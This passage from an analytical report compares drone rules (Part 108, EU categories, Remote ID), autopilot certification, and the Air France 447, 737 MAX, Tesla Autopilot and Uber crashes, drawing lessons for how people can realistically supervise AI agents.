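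AOPA (2025), the association of American aircraft owners and pilots, argued that this overturns a sound principle. Right of way has long depended largely on manoeuvrability, so a powered aircraft gives way to a balloon, which can hardly steer. Many drones can stop and hover, which suggests that they should yield. AOPA also disputed the idea that there is little crewed traffic near the ground, listing crop-dusters, seaplanes, rescue flights and power-line inspections. NAAA, the agricultural pilots' association, also warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

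AOPA's best evidence is a 2017 study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which modelled crewed aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots and estimated the chance that their pilots would spot a small drone. The chance was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those that hobbyists fly. The study modelled flight around airports, where crewed aircraft would mostly keep their priority under the proposal, and the largest Part 108 drones would be much easier to see. But a small drone is no easier to spot over farmland. The FAA had accepted that a remote pilot could not protect a distant drone by sight, yet it relied on the pilots of crewed aircraft to spot such drones and avoid a collision.

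Much of the remaining dispute is about money. The FAA had considered requiring transmitters in all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but rejected the idea because of the cost. AOPA replied that drone operators, as the newcomers, should pay to equip every BVLOS drone to detect aircraft without transmitters. Drone companies objected, and AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reports warnings about the cost and complexity of such equipment and its limits on small drones in cities. The business aviation association, NBAA (2025), suggested small portable transmitters, which would make every aircraft electronically visible without a full ADS-B installation. DroneUp, a drone operator, also favoured requiring transmitters in all crewed aircraft and opposed giving drones priority over aircraft without them, so the disagreement did not simply divide pilots from drone companies.

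On 28 January 2026, the FAA reopened the debate for 14 days with a notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). It reported that more than half of the roughly 3,100 comments had mentioned right of way. The agency asked which portable devices existed, how soon manufacturers could sell them in the United States, and whether a device could warn a pilot that it had stopped working. A warning matters because a pilot whose transmitter failed could otherwise lose the right of way under the proposed rule without knowing it.

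The final rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) noted that the US Government Accountability Office had meanwhile reported gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other. The FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the rule was still under review on the morning of 8 December, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The right-of-way provision may therefore change. The proposal is good evidence of which old assumptions the FAA stopped trusting, but it is still unknown whether the replacements are safe, because there is no accident record yet from flights under Part 108.

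### Operators who want to keep the controls

Some companies that stand to gain from Part 108 dislike its removal of the pilot role. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), summarising the comments, reported that many operators objected to the ban on traditional manual control. They also wanted a simple way to carry over their existing permissions, because the FAA would stop issuing new BVLOS waivers under Part 107. DroneUp considered "flight coordinator" a vague title for a safety job, and wanted to keep the certificated remote pilot because established roles make clear who is accountable.

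A September article on DroneXL (2025) proposed an extra category for low-risk flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). A certificated remote pilot would fly by hand or along a simple programmed route, and the rest of Part 108 would stay largely unchanged. The article calls this "human in the loop", although on the programmed routes the pilot would usually be on the loop, monitoring the flight and ready to intervene.

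The FAA's reasoning is strongest for a fleet, where no one could hand-fly every drone that got into trouble. It is weaker for a surveyor whose only drone passes behind a row of trees for two minutes. That pilot has one aircraft to manage, knows the site and can probably fly the drone back by hand. If the FAA made every BVLOS operator buy a highly automated system, it would repeat the mistake that followed from the broad definition of "aircraft" by applying duties meant for much larger operators to small ones.

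### Europe kept the pilot but defined the exception

The drone rules that the European Union adopted in 2019 sort flights by risk. In the "open" category, drones under 25 kilograms may fly below 120 metres without prior authorisation, provided they normally stay within the pilot's sight and away from crowds. Riskier flights, including most flights beyond the pilot's sight, fall into the "specific" category. Their operators usually have to assess the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and get approval from a national authority. The "certified" category covers operations such as carrying passengers. Its rules are the closest to those for crewed aviation and require certified aircraft and, where necessary, licensed pilots.

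The rules also define an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone that plans its own way around a storm therefore isn't autonomous if the pilot can still change its course, but a much simpler drone may be if the pilot has no way to interrupt it. Guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency excludes autonomous drones from the open category but allows automatic ones, which follow a preset route while a pilot stands ready to take control.

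In the specific category, an operator must name a remote pilot for each flight. For an autonomous operation, it must instead ensure that the pilot's responsibilities and tasks are properly allocated in every phase. This handles the missing pilot well, because the operator has to work out what the pilot used to do and assign each task to a person or system. A Part 108 flight without a coordinator would count as autonomous in Europe, but one with a coordinator probably would not, because the coordinator can change the drone's heading.

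However, a person overseeing twenty drones could meet this definition because they are able to intervene in any of them, yet may not notice in time that one needs it. The definition mentions no cockpit or controls, which would make it easier to apply to AI agents, but anyone who did so would still have to establish whether the overseer could act before the agent had finished.

### What Remote ID reveals

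An airliner has its registration painted on it in large characters. A small drone also carries a number, but nobody can read it from the ground. Remote ID is the electronic replacement, which Pilot Institute compares to a digital licence plate. The drone broadcasts a short radio message throughout its flight, and a suitable phone nearby can pick it up. The FAA completed the US rule in January 2021 and began enforcing it fully in March 2024.

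A drone with Remote ID built in broadcasts an identification number, its position, altitude and speed, the time, any emergency status, and the location of its control station. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's location. The message contains no name, but the FAA can match the number to its registration records and share the result with the police. A neighbour with a phone learns only where the drone is and where its pilot is standing. Some pilots objected to revealing even that much, and one challenged the rule in court on privacy grounds and lost in 2022.

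The message does not show why the drone is flying, who is paying for the flight, whether the operator has permission, or whether a person or software is steering. It also does not help prevent collisions with crewed aircraft, which, as DroneXL notes, cannot receive it. And it works only if the owner complies. Someone smuggling a phone into a prison can switch off the transmitter or build a drone without one.

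Part 108 would keep Remote ID, although the location of the controls will be less informative when a coordinator works in an office far from the flight. The European version also broadcasts the operator's registration number, which directly identifies whoever is responsible. The same distinction between identifying a machine and identifying the person or company behind it arises with AI agents.

### What carried over well

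Registration moved from crewed aircraft to drones with little difficulty. The United States has required it since 2015 for drones weighing more than 250 grams. A court struck the requirement down for hobbyists in 2017 because Congress had barred new rules for model aircraft, but Congress restored it within months. Registration depends on the owner giving a truthful name and address rather than on the pilot's eyesight or reflexes, so it is just as easy for a drone that flies itself.

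Incident reporting also transferred. Part 107 requires the remote pilot to report any serious injury, or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, within ten days. The Part 108 proposal keeps the $500 threshold and adds events that matter more when nobody is watching, such as unplanned landings, lost communications, data service failures, and security breaches that cause the operator to lose control of a drone. A report comes after the event, so the drone's speed and the pilot's location don't matter, but someone has to know that the event happened. Under Part 107 the pilot would normally have seen it. On an automated flight the evidence may exist only in a log, which is presumably why operators would have to record every flight path and manufacturers would have to keep flight data for at least two years.

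Crewed aviation already had risk tiers, with much stricter rules for an airline than for a private owner's weekend flights. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) calls this a "safety continuum" that balances public risk against the rigour of oversight, and credits it with the safe integration of more than 800,000 drones. The FAA is assessing its own work here, but the tiers do rest on facts that an inspector can check before take-off. Part 108 has five categories of population density. The lowest applies more than a mile from any group of ten people, and the highest within half a mile of a group of 2,500. Weight and fleet size also determine whether a company needs a permit or a full certificate. A drone remains in its tier as long as it stays inside its approved area, which the system checks during flight.

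Tiers can still go wrong when regulators use them to decide something the tiers don't measure. The density categories describe how many people a falling drone might hit, yet the proposal also uses the highest category to decide which aircraft gives way. AOPA saw no connection between the two, and its objection seems fair. Tiers for AI agents will be harder to design because agents have no weight and don't fly over people. Regulators would need other quantities that someone can check in advance, such as how much money an agent can move.

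Only the duties that relied on the pilot's senses, hands or presence failed, and only on certain flights. Part 107 would still govern drones that stay in sight. The conditions behind the 2016 rules all still hold for a roof inspector who flies one drone with a controller and a clear view, so the FAA has no reason to replace that person with an operations supervisor.

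## What did aircraft autopilot rules assume about the monitoring pilot?

An autopilot does most of the flying, but the pilot stays in the cockpit with working controls and a view out of the window. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow the settings or route the pilots have chosen. On a long flight, the crew may fly by hand for only a few minutes after take-off and before landing, and spend much of the rest monitoring. Many people imagine a similar job for whoever supervises an AI agent.

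### Certified equipment under a commander

US law treats the autopilot as equipment, so the pilot in command is responsible for the flight whether or not the autopilot is on. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* allows that pilot to depart from the general flight rules as far as an emergency requires, but the pilot must explain the departure in writing if the FAA asks.

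The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* also sets duties for manufacturers of large aircraft. Each pilot must have a button on the control wheel that quickly disconnects the autopilot. Disconnection must trigger a light and a sound that differ from every other cockpit warning. Pushing against the autopilot without disconnecting it must not create a new hazard. This version of the rule dates from 2006. FlightGlobal reported that a series of accidents and incidents had led regulators to demand systems that were more intuitive and failed more gently.

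The rule that an autopilot malfunction must not endanger the aircraft assumes that the pilot starts to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) gives manufacturers figures for testing this. It normally allows at least one second for the test pilot to recognise the fault. During climb, cruise or descent, the pilot then waits three seconds before acting. On approach the wait is one second, because the FAA expects pilots to be watching closely, and just above the runway there is no wait.

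The waiting times stop test pilots, who know a fault is coming, from reacting unrealistically fast. But nobody seems to know where the figures came from. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, found no studies to support them. The panel traced the three seconds back to guidance from 1968, when crews monitored their autopilots constantly. As autopilots became more reliable, pilots had less reason to watch them so closely, which weakened the assumption of constant monitoring.

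### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with two jobs, monitoring the system and taking over when it goes wrong, and automation makes both harder.

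Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be good at controlling it. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, and they then need more skill than average. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. An operator who must act at once has to decide with very little information.

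Monitoring is no easier. Citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for checking those decisions.

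Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until operators can no longer recover. Where a process can go wrong within seconds, the response must be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

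### What the experiments found

Her paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements, so it matters how well experiments support it. Mackworth had studied the problem in the 1940s, after radar operators on wartime patrols missed signals. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move in regular steps around a blank clock face and had to report any double steps, which occurred 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three.

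Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end, so Bainbridge's claim that effective watching becomes impossible after half an hour is too strong. But a safeguard that misses one failure in four is a poor one, and serious autopilot failures are far rarer than Mackworth's signals, which came 24 times an hour.

Pilots also have other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on people who share a task with a machine. In one, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it varied. The difference disappeared when watching the engines was their only task. Parasuraman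 and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, and that experts are prone to it too.

The review also covers research on automation bias. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots who received a false engine fire message shut down the engine, even though the other instruments showed it was healthy. According to the review, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

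The evidence on lost skill is more mixed. In 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off more and more of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge had predicted that both kinds of skill would decline.

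A year earlier, Casner's team had given 18 airline pilots emergencies they had trained for, including a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilots responded well when the emergency came in the usual training sequence, but their responses were slower and varied much more when it came unexpectedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that even for the expected emergencies, their response times were substantially longer than those in the FAA's guidance. Some FAA studies of private pilots found delays of many minutes.

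### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not fly safely on inconsistent readings, so it disconnected with a warning. The captain was on a rest break, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, without knowing what had gone wrong.

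The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded for much of that time. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

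The autopilot did roughly what the rules call for when it disconnected and warned the crew. US rules limit how sharply an aircraft may move when the autopilot disconnects, and the A330 was still flying normally when the co-pilots took control. But they did not understand the situation, and such understanding is harder for an engineer to guarantee. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, recounts the French finding that a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes or find the right procedure.

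The French investigators examined about a dozen earlier cases in which crews of similar Airbus aircraft experienced the same fault and kept control. The assumption that a pilot can take over was therefore true most of the time, which made its weakness easy to miss.

### The 737 MAX: four seconds on paper

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the plane's nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS was not an autopilot, since it worked only while the pilots were flying by hand, and most pilots didn't know it existed. But Boeing's safety case relied on a pilot correcting its failures, much as the autopilot rule does.

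MCAS could activate on a reading from one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor set it off on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. In March 2019 a faulty sensor set it off on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed and killed 157.

Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that this rating assumed that pilots would easily recognise the resulting movement, counter it immediately without exceptional skill, and, if it continued, treat it as a runaway stabiliser. Pilots were familiar with that fault and had memorised the procedure for it, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

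Official reports differ in how precisely they state the time Boeing allowed for a pilot to respond. The NTSB quotes guidance that the pilot will take "immediate action" and gives no figure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives four seconds: one to recognise the problem and three to react. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in that time, which a pilot should easily be able to correct. A 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also gives four seconds, but it cites the review and the FAA's autopilot guidance, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

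The three-second wait was meant to set a minimum delay before a test pilot responded to a fault. Manufacturers seem to have used it to predict that an airline pilot, on an ordinary flight and not expecting a fault, would take at most four seconds to respond correctly.

Boeing had evidence against this prediction. The House staff found that in a 2012 simulator test, one of the company's test pilots needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". CBS News reported that six internal documents mentioned the test. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about it, and was not legally required to.

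Boeing's simulator tests also did not recreate what a crew would experience, because its engineers moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the same sensor also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts about speed and altitude. Unlike a stabiliser that runs away continuously, MCAS stopped when the pilots corrected it with the switches on their control wheels, then could start again five seconds later. On Lion Air 610 this happened more than 20 times in six minutes.

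By the NTSB's timings, the Ethiopian captain first used those switches about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move. The crew later switched off the motor, as the procedure required, but too late for a safe takeover, because the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling against it. They apparently switched the motor back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

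Another Lion Air crew survived the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the crash. According to the House staff, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had worked out what was happening and told that crew which switches to use. Some people blamed the pilots or the airlines' maintenance, though the captain of the flight that crashed had more than 5,100 hours on 737s. If a design needs a third pilot who happens to be there, its safety assessment should not rate the fault as one that any crew would handle.

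The rules for modified aircraft had made the mistake easier to make. Boeing certified the MAX as a version of the existing 737, and FAA guidance on which changes were "substantial" focused on large structural changes, not on software or the crew's role. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing never assessed MCAS under the rule on whether crews can use new cockpit systems safely. Although the older aircraft was a good analogy for the MAX's wings and cabin doors, it was a poor one for what the pilots would have to do.

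### What regulators changed

Air France 447 and other accidents led regulators to pay more attention to manual flying. In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Later that year it required simulator training in full stalls and unreliable airspeed readings, which US airlines had to provide by 2019. These measures resemble Bainbridge's remedy of regular practice.

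After the MAX crashes, regulators first reduced what the pilots had to do. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event, and never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could counter with the control column. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for its crews.

Regulators then reexamined these assumptions. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider every alert a crew might face and that the FAA develop tested methods for checking how pilots respond. In December 2020, Congress passed a certification reform law. The text on govinfo bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic response times, backed by test data or other technical evidence. The ban takes effect only after the FAA issues related regulations. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets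 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to revise its guidance on reaction times by the end of 2025, seven years after the first crash.

Regulators also reconsidered which pilots should take part in evaluations. Since December 2021, the boards that set training standards for new airliners have had to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, according to FlightGlobal. The manufacturers' association GAMA published guidance on choosing pilots for evaluations in *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). These reforms keep the pilot as the last safeguard but require better evidence that the pilot can fill that role.

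### Why flying became so safe anyway

The two MAX crashes don't show that autopilots made flying dangerous. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated in *Airline safety* that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both crashes. Better engines, weather forecasts and collision warnings also contributed, so autopilots don't account for the whole improvement. But airlines were increasingly using autopilots over those decades, and the improvement would be hard to explain if supervising automation always failed.

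This is partly because an autopilot has a narrow task. The FAA describes its main purpose as helping the crew with basic control and short-term guidance. Planning the flight is a separate function. Engineers can list most of the ways such a system might fail and test for them, and regulators can examine each new function before passengers depend on it. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that when Embraer developed an automated take-off system for one of its jets, the FAA proposed special conditions for that function alone. An agent that makes and changes its own plans has no comparable list of functions.

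Airliners also fly with two trained pilots, one flying and the other monitoring. A second person doesn't remove automation bias, but can share the work and question a decision. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the FAA withdrew permission to fly certain Cessna Citations, which are smaller jets, with one pilot. The agency cited safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the conditions. Airline pilots must also hold a qualification for each type of aircraft and regularly train in a simulator, where they can practise handling failures that most of them will never face in flight.

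Trained people also do more than follow procedures. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists too often treat variation in what people do as a fault to eliminate, when training and procedures depend on people's ability to adapt. The off-duty pilot who saved the earlier Lion Air flight showed this ability. A supervisor who can only click "approve" has much less room to help in this way.

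Operators must report accidents and serious incidents so that others can learn from them, and flight recorders preserve evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Reports can still be incomplete. After the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain reported the alerts but not the use of the switches that had solved the problem, so the next crew didn't know the switches had worked. Investigators independent of the airline and manufacturer examine crashes. The NTSB took part in the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations because the aircraft were American-made, and it publicly criticised methods that the FAA had accepted.

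People who compare AI agents to autopilots usually focus on the most visible part of this arrangement, a machine that works while a person watches and can switch it off. They tend to leave out the second crew member, the simulators, the compulsory reports and the outside investigators, and often the autopilot's narrow task. The safety record depends on all of these together, so it is weak evidence for letting one finance manager, with other work to do and no practice at handling failures, supervise an agent that pays invoices.

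*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation research and includes some of these missing conditions in its definition of human oversight. An organisation has to assign the role to particular people, train them, and give them enough time and resources. Otherwise they may be responsible for preventing harm without really being able to prevent it. To make its trial with wrong account numbers more realistic, the company with the invoice agent could run it without warning on a busy afternoon and time how long the finance manager takes to stop the payments. It could then base the agent's payment limits on that time rather than on a guess.

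## What happened when drivers were asked to supervise automated cars?

Carmakers gave ordinary drivers a job much like the monitoring pilot's, though drivers need only a driving licence and often travel alone. Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches, but in almost all of them the driver still has to watch the road and correct the car's mistakes. Crash investigators, courts and regulators now have about a decade of evidence on how well drivers do this.

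### Six levels and one change of driver

Most discussion of automated cars uses a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published in 2014. The table is based on the summary in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American motor insurers.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
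|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system |
| 3 | Drives, in some conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives, in some conditions, without needing a person as backup | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

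Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 gives the system one more task, but moving to Level 3 makes the system the driver. A person using a Level 2 system may not be steering or using the pedals, but they are still the driver because they must watch for hazards, such as a child stepping off the pavement. At Level 3, the system must detect those hazards, and the person can read email until the car alerts them to take over.

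SAE applies its levels to features, so one car may have a Level 2 system for motorways and only Level 1 cruise control in town. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the feature to work and what it expects the user to do.

### Why the middle levels are hard

Level 2 drivers have to stay alert for rare events, much like Mackworth's volunteers. In 2013 Google let employees try cars that drove themselves on motorways under the employees' supervision. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, said in 2017 that cameras had recorded some of them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. Google gave up on supervised driving and concentrated on cars that would need no driver.

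Level 3 is more realistic about attention because it lets the driver look away. But the system then has to recognise, in time for the driver to take over, that it is approaching something it cannot handle. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the car to warn the driver with a "transition demand". Except in a severe failure, the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds after the warning starts. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car slows down and stops with its hazard lights on. The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h, at which a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

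Ten seconds is enough for most people but perhaps not for everyone. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing was wrong, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Nobody was hurrying them, so the longest times are weak evidence of how long drivers would take in an emergency. But a driver with both hands on the wheel may still not know what the traffic is doing, a problem familiar from Air France 447. The automatic stop is therefore the most important part of the regulation, although a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

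### What investigators found in Tesla's crashes

Tesla sold the public Autopilot, a system that drivers had to supervise. It combined cruise control that kept a distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Tesla classed the combination as Level 2. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating in 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road.

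In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer.

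NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes what drivers did before the 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people and injured 49. Investigators could tell how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In March 2023, a Tesla in North Carolina hit a child getting off a school bus at highway speed. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child.

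These drivers had passed Tesla's check on their attention. At the time, the check relied mainly on sensing a slight force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while reading a message. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier, because it combined a weak check with a system that was easy to switch on and took a great deal of control. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and Autosteer then switched off. Other makers' systems paused and resumed by themselves, so drivers could make small corrections and stay involved.

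NHTSA studied only crashes, so its figures don't show how often drivers caught a mistake in time, or whether Autopilot made driving more or less dangerous overall. Tesla's published crash rates don't settle this either, because they mostly count crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. But the investigation is good evidence of how supervision fails, since in most of the frontal crashes the driver had time to act and didn't use it.

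### Did the recall work?

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. It accepted that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the changes included larger alerts and a week's suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

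On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA staff tested cars with and without the update while the cabin camera was covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began.

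NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of the total, had been updated by January 2026. That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it measures installations, not whether drivers now watch the road. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to the second inquiry. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. Tesla steered owners towards Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable paid system that they also have to watch.

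### The test car in Tempe

Professional supervisors can fail in the same way. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the car to eventually need no driver, but during testing it paid an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary.

The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking off while its own system was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

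The NTSB, which investigates serious road crashes as well as air accidents, concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the board's view that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

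Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide in 2020 but declined to charge Uber. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. According to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023), her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app, not at the television show playing on her own phone. If so, she still wasn't watching the road, but she was distracted by her employer's own software.

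### How a jury divided the blame

The civil case *Benavides v. Tesla* ended with responsibility divided more evenly. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through a junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

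In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), compensatory damages were $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

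Tesla's supporters have a serious argument, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed, and knew that he was supposed to watch the road. The plaintiffs said the car lacked software limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July, argues that none of these features was customary in 2019 and that the braking could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, three state attorneys general also want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least reduce the punitive damages.

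The braking argument seems stronger than the camera argument. In June 2019, two months after the crash, IIHS noted that Cadillac's Super Cruise already used a camera to check whether the driver was looking ahead. Such cameras were rare, but Tesla could have fitted and used one. It is harder to say whether a warning would have made McGee look up in time. Some drivers will also defeat any assistance system. In July 2026, Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that a driver in Texas had pressed the accelerator fully before the car hit a house and killed a woman inside.

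The jury held the driver, as supervisor, mainly responsible, but it also held Tesla responsible for a design that made it easier to stop supervising. Tesla had told drivers to stay alert, but that was not enough to escape liability. If the verdict survives, it will give carmakers a reason to care how drivers behave.

### What drivers thought "Autopilot" meant

Plaintiffs in several Tesla cases also blamed the name Autopilot, which compares the car's system to an aircraft's. Pilots are expected to monitor an autopilot, so drivers who understood the comparison properly would keep watching. Many drivers seem to have understood it differently.

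In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) analysed a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random, and gave only the systems' names. Forty-eight per cent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any of the other names, which included "Traffic Jam Assist" and "ProPilot Assist". Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with "Autopilot", against 3% for the others. "Autopilot" had the highest figure for every behaviour in the survey.

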